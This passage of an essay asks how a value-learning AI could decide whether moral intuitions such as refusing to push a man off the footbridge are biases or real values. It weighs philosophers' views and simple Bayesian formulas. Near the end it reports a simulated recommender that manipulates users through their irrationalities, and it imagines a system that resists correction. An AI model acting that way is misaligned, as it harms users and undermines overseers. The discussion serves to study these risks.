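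On this account, the intuition might be well informed but concern a different question from the one the philosopher asked. A person who could push a stranger off a bridge without hesitation may well be dangerous, but it doesn't follow that pushing is wrong when it is certain to save five lives. An act utilitarian can agree that we should distrust people who find pushing easy.

The larger difficulty is that someone learning morality often finds out only whether other people approve, whereas someone learning to drive finds out quickly when she has braked too late. With only that feedback, a moral learner might become very good at detecting what her society condemns, and in a slave-owning society she would have learned that slavery was normal. Railton can point to other feedback, such as visible suffering and the breakdown of trust, but people don't see all the suffering they cause. A learned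 intuition deserves more trust when the learner could see the results of getting it wrong.

### Approximations to an agreement

Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman take a middle position, which they call resource-rational contractualism. In their view, morality helps people with different interests find arrangements they would all accept. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate until they agreed, but this is nearly always impossible, so people use easier methods that approximate the result. They follow an established rule, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or imagine how a negotiation would go. A sensible thinker spends more effort when the stakes are high or the usual rule doesn't seem to fit.

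Suppose your neighbour is away and a film company offers him a large sum, but only if someone paints his front door blue today. There is a good rule against painting other people's doors, but you can be fairly sure he would agree to an exception. Someone who refuses simply because of the rule has used a quick method where a little more thought would have led to a better decision.

The theory explains how a judgment can be wrong even when the person making it is thinking well. Imagine 1,000 occasions on which someone believes that she must harm one person to help several others, and suppose that she is right on only five of them. If she never does it, she makes five mistakes. If she judges each case on its merits and gets 98% of them right, she makes 20. The strict rule is the better policy for her, even though it gives the wrong answer in all five cases where the harm would be justified.

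A value learner with more time and better information than she has might be able to recognise some of those five occasions. It would then have a reason to depart from her verdict without thinking her unreasonable. But it would need to be very accurate, because if it wrongly identified six of the other 995 occasions as exceptions, it would do worse than the rule.

Sunstein similarly allowed that firm moral heuristics might produce better results than any feasible alternative. But he measured mistakes by weak consequentialism, while Levine and colleagues measure them by what people would agree to. That standard is also contested, and it doesn't clearly settle the trolley cases. If six people had to choose a policy before learning who would be the one and who the five, each would have a five-in-six chance of survival if the bystander intervenes and a one-in-six chance if she doesn't. They would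 presumably favour intervening in both the switch and footbridge cases. If they negotiated after learning their positions, the one whom intervention would kill would object in both.

Neither agreement reproduces the trolley asymmetry. To derive the asymmetry, one would have to argue that the parties are choosing a general rule for everyday life. They might fear a rule that lets strangers seize them for the benefit of others more than a rule that lets strangers redirect existing threats. This is possible, but it has to be shown. Otherwise one could call any popular judgment an efficient approximation by adjusting the imagined agreement until it matched.

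### Order effects, omission bias and the trolley asymmetry

The case for calling departures mistakes is strongest for order effects. When the debunking argument is applied to the order of scenarios instead of the agent's use of personal force, its moral premise is that this order is morally irrelevant. That is almost impossible to deny. Berker's objection has little force here because everyone already accepts the premise. Kahane's objection doesn't apply because the argument doesn't depend on how the judgment evolved.

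Reading the push case first might draw attention to the claims of the person who will die. If so, the people who read the switch case first overlooked something, and their judgment was less well informed. That would explain the inconsistency without making both answers right. Adler suggested a different defence, that the habit of responding to framing might belong to the best set of rules for beings for whom long deliberation is impractical. This would justify having the habit, but it wouldn't make the same act right for readers who saw one order and wrong for those who saw the other. However, the argument from order doesn't discredit a judgment that stays the same in both orders.

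Omission bias is part mistake and part moral evidence. Sunstein argues that harmful acts usually are worse than harmful omissions. A murderer normally wants the victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who fails to rescue a drowning man may want nothing of the kind. People then apply the same distinction to cases where the motives and results are the same. Christopher Anderson suggested that people may also err because they notice the consequences of their actions more than those of their omissions. If so, they would be learning from a biased sample and would overestimate the risks of acting. This would be a serious problem for Railton's defence of intuition.

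These explanations are most damaging in the vaccination case, where the vaccine and the disease threaten the same child. A parent who refuses a vaccine half as deadly as the disease doubles her child's risk of death. She might say that she could not bear to have caused the death, but that reason concerns her own feelings, and it is the child who would face the added risk.

The distinction between causing and allowing harm is easier to defend in the story about the tennis player and the salad dressing. Many moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, even when the intention and outcome are identical. People also don't always apply the distinction thoughtlessly. Ilana Ritov reported that people who treat a value as absolute, such as not destroying a species, show a stronger omission bias and keep to it after learning that action would bring a better result. Some would refuse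 to cause the extinction of one species to save five. Sunstein answered that such values become less absolute once people attend to the trade-offs. That may be true, but people who give up an absolute value under pressure haven't necessarily discovered that it was a mistake.

The two parts of the trolley asymmetry need to be judged separately. The part that depends on personal force may well be a mistake, since few people would defend it as a principle, though Railton's suggestion about trust may explain why the reaction is useful. The part that depends on using someone as a means is much harder to dismiss, because Kantians and defenders of double effect accept the distinction on reflection and can say why it matters. An opponent has to argue against their reasons as well as explain how the intuition arose.

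Someone who decides that personal force is irrelevant must still choose how to make her judgments consistent. She could judge the push less harshly or the trapdoor more harshly. Most discussions assume the first, because they treat the aversion to force as an addition to an otherwise accurate judgment. Thomson's explanation allows for the second, since she thinks people need something as blunt as a push to see what they are doing to the man.

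## How could a value learner weigh a departure it cannot classify for certain?

If a value learner can't tell for certain whether people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge is a mistake, it can give the refusal partial weight, as a scientist does with a reading from an instrument she only half trusts. The economist Robin Hanson described moral reasoning in roughly this way in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), where he compared the search for moral principles to drawing a curve through scattered data points.

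### Fitting principles to judgments

In Hanson's comparison, the data points are people's judgments about particular cases, and the curve is a set of principles that covers all cases. A curve through every point usually has to be very complicated, while a simple curve misses some points, and whoever draws it has to explain those judgments as errors. Choosing a curve therefore requires a model of how judgments go wrong and a prior, which is how plausible each set of principles seemed before anyone looked at the cases.

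The larger the errors one expects, the more one should prefer simple principles. Suppose one principle says to save the most lives, and a longer one adds that nobody may be used as a means. They agree about every case in the data except the footbridge. People rate the push −3, which is what the longer principle predicts, while the simple one predicts 0. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this rating favours the longer principle by a factor of

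e^(9/(2σ²)).

If σ is 1, the factor is 90, and someone who initially found the simple principle ten times as plausible as the longer one would end up favouring the longer one by 9 to 1. If σ is 4, the factor is only 1.3, and the same person would still favour the simple one by more than 7 to 1. Hanson uses this kind of difference to explain how people with similar intuitions can reach different reflective equilibria.

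A learner can also combine a theory with people's judgments without choosing between principles. Suppose a theory rates an act 0, and the learner's uncertainty about the theory has a standard deviation of 2. People rate the act −3, with an error whose standard deviation is σ. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each rating by the inverse of its variance:

estimate = (0/2² − 3/σ²) / (1/2² + 1/σ²) = −3 × 4/(4 + σ²).

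| Standard deviation of the error in people's judgment | Weight on the judgment | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −3.0 |
| 1 | 80% | −2.4 |
| 2 | 50% | −1.5 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.6 |

The top row is what Hanson calls extreme intuitionism, which takes every judgment about a case at face value. The bottom row might suit a judgment that flips when the questions come in a different order. Someone with no doubts about the theory would give it a standard deviation of 0, so her estimate would stay at 0 whatever people said.

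The learner may be unable to tell which row applies. Suppose it assigns equal probability to σ = 1 (the judgment is mostly sound) and σ = 4 (it is mostly bias). A rating of −3 is almost equally probable either way, so the odds hardly change, and the estimate falls halfway between −2.4 and −0.6, at −1.5. The learner can act on this estimate even though it still can't tell whether the judgment is a mistake.

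### Errors that everyone shares

Asking more people reduces some errors but not others. Suppose each answer contains a bias that all respondents share, with standard deviation β, and some individual noise, with standard deviation *s*. The error in the average of *n* answers then has variance

σ² = β² + *s*²/*n*.

With *s* = 3 and 70,000 respondents, the number who answered the Moral Machine's trolley cases, the second term is about 0.0001. If there is no shared bias, people's judgment gets almost all the weight and the estimate is −3. If β is 4, the estimate is −0.6, and asking another million people would barely change it.

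The survey can't show which of these is right. The spread of answers can be used to estimate *s*, but a shared bias shifts everyone's answers by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The learner's designer therefore has to assume a value for β, which is a statistical version of the impossibility result for value learners.

A designer may also have a view about a bias's direction. If she believes that personal force lowers ratings by 2 points without good reason, she should raise −3 to −1 before weighing it. With σ = 1, the estimate becomes −0.8 instead of −2.4. This correction depends on her being right that personal force doesn't matter morally.

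The philosopher Michael Huemer (2008) is more hopeful about getting reliable conclusions from unreliable judgments. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he imagines a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four report four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the two who agree are probably right, because they are unlikely to have given the same wrong number by chance. Similarly, if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, the accurate ones would tend to fit together, while the inaccurate ones would mostly conflict.

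He is replying to Sharon Street, who argued that if our moral judgments were badly distorted from the start, we could assess them only by using other distorted judgments. She compared this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

But the detective's witnesses hadn't conferred, whereas people share an evolutionary history and often a culture. Agreement on a licence number is also stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, because there are many possible wrong numbers but only one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Huemer is discussing a large set of intuitions about different questions, which is less likely to fit together by accident. A shared bias could still produce such a set, since favouring one's own group would lead to similar verdicts about war, trade and charity.

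A more basic doubt is whether moral intuitions are like measurements at all. We know how heat affects a thermometer, and we can check the thermometer in melting ice. Huemer thinks that intuitions inform us about moral facts much as observations inform us about physical ones, but he concedes that their reliability must have a different explanation, which is controversial. Evolution doesn't readily explain it. He notes that our ancestors were more likely to survive if they had accurate beliefs about where predators were, but natural selection would favour values that promoted reproduction whether or not they were correct.

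If no moral facts exist apart from people's attitudes, it isn't clear what would count as an error in an intuition. A value learner can partly avoid this problem by aiming at what a person would want after reflection, so that an error is the gap between her present judgment and her later one. But reflection may create an opinion where she had none, and different arguments might have created a different one. In that case, there is no fixed later judgment to compare with her present one. The formula is still useful because designers who use it must state how much error they are assuming.

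### Four tests for the size of the error

Researchers can test how stable a judgment is by asking about the same case in equivalent words or in a different order. If people rate an act −4 under one wording and −2 under another, the two ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the learner should assume an error of at least roughly that size. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of academics, order changed the rating of diverting the boxcar much more than the rating of the push. By this test, the learner should trust the verdict on diverting the boxcar less than the refusal to push, which is the reverse of what most debunkers recommend.

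The test would wrongly discount judgments that respond to information in the wording. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, describe two treatments, one with a 10% death rate and the other with a 90% survival rate. Most people prefer the second, although the rates are identical. But a doctor might choose the more positive description because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who responds to it may be picking up the doctor's opinion. The test would also penalise someone who sees strong reasons on both sides of a dilemma. A small change of wording might change her verdict even if neither reason is an error. The paired-frame test for omission bias has a similar weakness, since some theories treat acting and refraining differently.

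Researchers can test how stable a person's judgment is by asking her the same question weeks apart. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *r* each time. Two independent answers then differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). If they differ 32% of the time, *r* is 0.8, so a learner that saw only one answer should allow for a one-in-five chance that it goes against her usual view.

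A value learner could use people's confidence as a rough guide to how much weight a departure deserves. *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) cites evidence that people's strong, confident moral judgments tend to be stable over time and across circumstances. But people can also hold a prejudice confidently for life. Treating stability as a sign of reliability would also wrongly discount changes of mind made for good reasons. Someone who starts to object to a factory farm after visiting it would look unreliable, even if her second answer was better.

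Some judgments disappear once people consider a case they had overlooked. Huemer's example is the principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. It sounds right until one imagines two assassins firing at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but the other would have killed him anyway. Moral principles can fail in the same way, so it makes sense to show people difficult cases before recording their views.

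However, a judgment's surviving a little reflection is weak evidence, since making academics pause did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. The learner also has to ask people for a considered verdict rather than a feeling, because a claim can still seem true to someone who has rejected it. Huemer gives the example of an axiom of early set theory that most people find intuitive even when they know it leads to contradictions. Testing judgments by reflection also favours articulate people. It would wrongly discard values that people can't defend in an argument, since someone who gives in to a clever opponent may have been right.

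A value learner could give a departure more weight when people with no stake in it agree on the judgment. Courts keep the friends, relatives and enemies of the accused off the jury, and Huemer thinks we should be similarly wary of moral intuitions that benefit the people who hold them. Hanson gives the example of the belief that slaves could not manage freedom and that slaveholders should protect them from it. People may have held this belief sincerely, but it benefited slaveholders.

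A learner that applied this test in a slave-owning society would also have excluded the slaves, who had the most to gain from abolition and knew best what slavery was like. People with a stake are often the best informed, which is why courts let victims testify but not sit on the jury. On some questions, such as how to treat animals, nobody passes the test, because every human respondent belongs to the species that benefits from discounting animals' interests.

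The aversion to personal force does fairly well on at least two of these tests. It reappears when the story changes from trolleys to speedboats, and people who read about the footbridge case have nothing to gain from the man's survival. Critics still consider it a bias because they think muscle power shouldn't matter, and none of the tests addresses that objection.

### Proposals for correcting moral judgments

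Hanson looks for signs of error in a judgment's origin, but he doesn't think a judgment is suspect merely because it evolved. Most intelligent social species would probably come to approve of keeping promises, so we can trust that judgment more than one that depends on an accident of our ancestors' environment. He also counts hidden bias towards oneself or one's group as a sign of error.

Hanson applies both signs to health care. In his account, our ancestors cared for the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies. Health care suited this because it was an occasional large expense, whereas modern insurance turns it into a regular small one. People also seem unaware of the motive and believe that they care only about the patient's health. Hanson concludes that we should distrust our special intuitions about health care and instead apply principles that fit our judgments in other areas. A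 learner could use this approach to correct a whole group of judgments at once. But the correction can't be more certain than the evolutionary account behind it, and Hanson acknowledges that no overall account of how these behaviours evolved is widely accepted.

An evolutionary theory of error can also support opposite corrections. A learner could take evolved values as its target and treat a judgment as mistaken when it goes wrong outside the conditions it evolved for, as a taste for sugar does where food is plentiful. By that standard, the belief that we owe far more to our own children than to strangers is usually not mistaken. Huemer, however, lists the same belief as suspicious because natural selection would have favoured it whether or not it was true. Even if evolution explains the belief, the designer has to decide whether that explanation counts for or against it.

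Huemer looks for a large body of intuitions that fit together. He advises against relying on intuitions that are peculiar to one culture or flatter it, or that favour reproduction or oneself. He thinks emotion, culture and evolution are especially likely to influence intuitions about specific cases, while general principles tend to overlook unusual cases. He puts most trust in formal intuitions, such as the principle that whatever is better than one option must also be better than anything that option beats. These could help a learner detect inconsistency. But, as Huemer says, they aren't judgments that anything is good or bad, so the learner can't use them alone to decide whether to push the man.

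The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that curve fitting applies to moral philosophy as well as to science, according to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics*. His doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), recommends being especially suspicious of judgments that fit a known pattern of bias, even when we feel sure that the bias isn't the whole explanation. He also thinks we should assess a moral view by how it does across whole classes of cases, instead of dismissing it because of a few counterexamples. McCloskey's story about the sheriff who frames an innocent man would then count against utilitarianism without refuting it.

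Beckstead bases this distrust on the absurd practices that past societies accepted, experiments showing that irrelevant factors affect our judgments, and deep inconsistencies in common moral convictions. The historical evidence is a good reason for humility, but it can't justify distrusting all our moral judgments, because we rely on some of them when we call those practices absurd.

Cecchini and colleagues propose a research programme for deciding which values AI systems should follow. Researchers would first collect people's strong, automatic moral judgments in experiments designed to reduce bias. Simple tools for reducing bias include drawing attention to how a problem is framed, which can weaken framing effects, and describing how events might have turned out differently, which can reduce hindsight bias. Researchers would then look for reasons that support the judgments and leave the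 remaining conflicts to political debate.

Unlike Huemer, Cecchini and colleagues give no general priority to abstract intuitions. In their example, an engineering association's rule against age discrimination conflicts with the common view that a self-driving car should save the young first if it can't avoid an accident, and neither automatically overrides the other. They call a conflict reasonable if both sides are free of demonstrable bias and have good reasons, and they would not expect ethical theory to settle it. Many contested departures would probably be reasonable conflicts. Labeling them that way is more honest than averaging the opposing views into one number, though the system still needs some rule to follow when deliberation ends.

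They also face the objection that their method is circular, because researchers must hold some norms before they can identify a bias. They accept this and borrow their norms from liberal democracy and scientific practice. Those norms are enough to classify racial prejudice and miscalculated risks as biases, but they don't settle the trolley asymmetry because they don't cover personal force.

Kidney allocation shows both the appeal and the limits of idealised judgments, which are the judgments people would make if they were informed, impartial and thoughtful. Suppose a hospital asks the public which of two patients should receive a donated kidney, and people favour the one who doesn't drink by 2 points. When they learn that both patients would benefit equally, the preference drops to 0.5 points. Most of the original preference apparently came from a mistaken guess about medical benefit, so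 the hospital has good reason to use the lower figure.

If the preference had stayed at 2, that might have been because people thought drinkers deserve less, and more medical information would not show whether desert should matter. The hospital also has to decide what to hide from respondents. Hiding the patients' ages prevents prejudice against the old, but it also prevents people from acting on the view that everyone should get a chance at a full life. So whoever designs the ideal conditions has already answered part of the moral question.

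### What the two mistakes cost

A learner that misclassifies a departure either discards a real value or entrenches a bias. Let *p* be the probability that the departure is a bias, *V* the cost of discarding a real value and *B* the cost of keeping a bias. Discarding the departure has the lower expected cost only if

*p* > *V*/(*V* + *B*).

If discarding a real value is nine times as bad as keeping a bias, the learner should keep the departure unless it is more than 90% sure that the departure is a bias.

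The case for setting *V* high is that people may not notice when a value disappears from a system's decisions, and may gradually stop caring about it if the system also advises them. But entrenching a bias can also do great harm. A system that had learned its values from a slave-owning society, and then resisted correction, would have preserved slavery. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a more ordinary case from a field experiment on recommendations, in which some people clicked on links because they couldn't find the information they wanted. A system that treated every click as a sign of interest would have made the problem worse.

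For contested departures, the harm from each possible error is as disputed as the classification. If the refusal to push is a bias, keeping it leads to four more deaths than pushing would. If it is sound, discarding it leads to a killing that wrongs the man. The theories disagree about how many lives would make up for that wrong, so the formula can't give an answer they would all accept.

The learner may be able to wait and consult people, which is sensible for a kidney policy, but in an emergency waiting is also a choice. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would stay on course and hit the three, which they point out isn't neutral. They argue that correcting any bias requires choosing what the correct behaviour would be, so a model with fewer biases is not necessarily a better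 decision maker.

They consider keeping only the biases that work well in practice, but note that people must first decide what counts as working well, which varies with the situation and with their values. Their article is a commentary with no new experiment. Its argument is convincing for contested departures but weaker for framing departures, because someone can object to contradictory answers without knowing which one is right.

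Even a learner that classifies biases correctly may be dangerous, because whoever knows people's biases can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day. Each video has five features that relate to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that relate to her irrationalities. If Δ*R* is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ*p* the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses, she watches to the end with probability

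e^(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²).

Her own reward from watching is 10 − 100Δ*R*², and doing something else is worth 0. Only her preferences affect her reward, but the tricks also affect what she watches. Suppose Δ*R*² is 0.07 and Δ*p*² is 0.70 for one video. She finishes it 46% of the time, and watching it is worth +3 to her. For another video, Δ*R*² is 0.12 and Δ*p*² is 0.14. She finishes that one 77% of the time, although watching it is worth −2 to her.

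The full simulation, averaged over 150 users, gave similar results. A system that had full information about the users and was designed to get them to finish videos succeeded about 77% of the time and left them with a reward of about −2.4. A system that chose the videos they preferred succeeded only 46% of the time, but their reward was about +3. Among the systems designed to get users to finish videos, the one that started with information only about their preferences did the least harm, though it became more harmful as it learned their irrationalities. The one that started with information only about their irrationalities did the most harm at first and less as it learned what they liked.

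These results partly follow from the model's assumptions, since Gorman and Armstrong gave the tricks no value to the user. They also show that the harm depends on the system's goal, because the system that served users' preferences was equally well informed. But a value learner that is still working out what people want can't yet be sure its goal is right. If it builds a detailed model of human error while it is still unsure, it gains power over people before it can safely have that power.

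Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend teaching a system human preferences directly, instead of teaching it biases and letting it deduce the preferences from behaviour. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, specifies that the preferences should be labelled as such. This is good advice where people agree on the labels. For a departure such as the refusal to push, someone would first have to decide whether to label it a preference or a bias.
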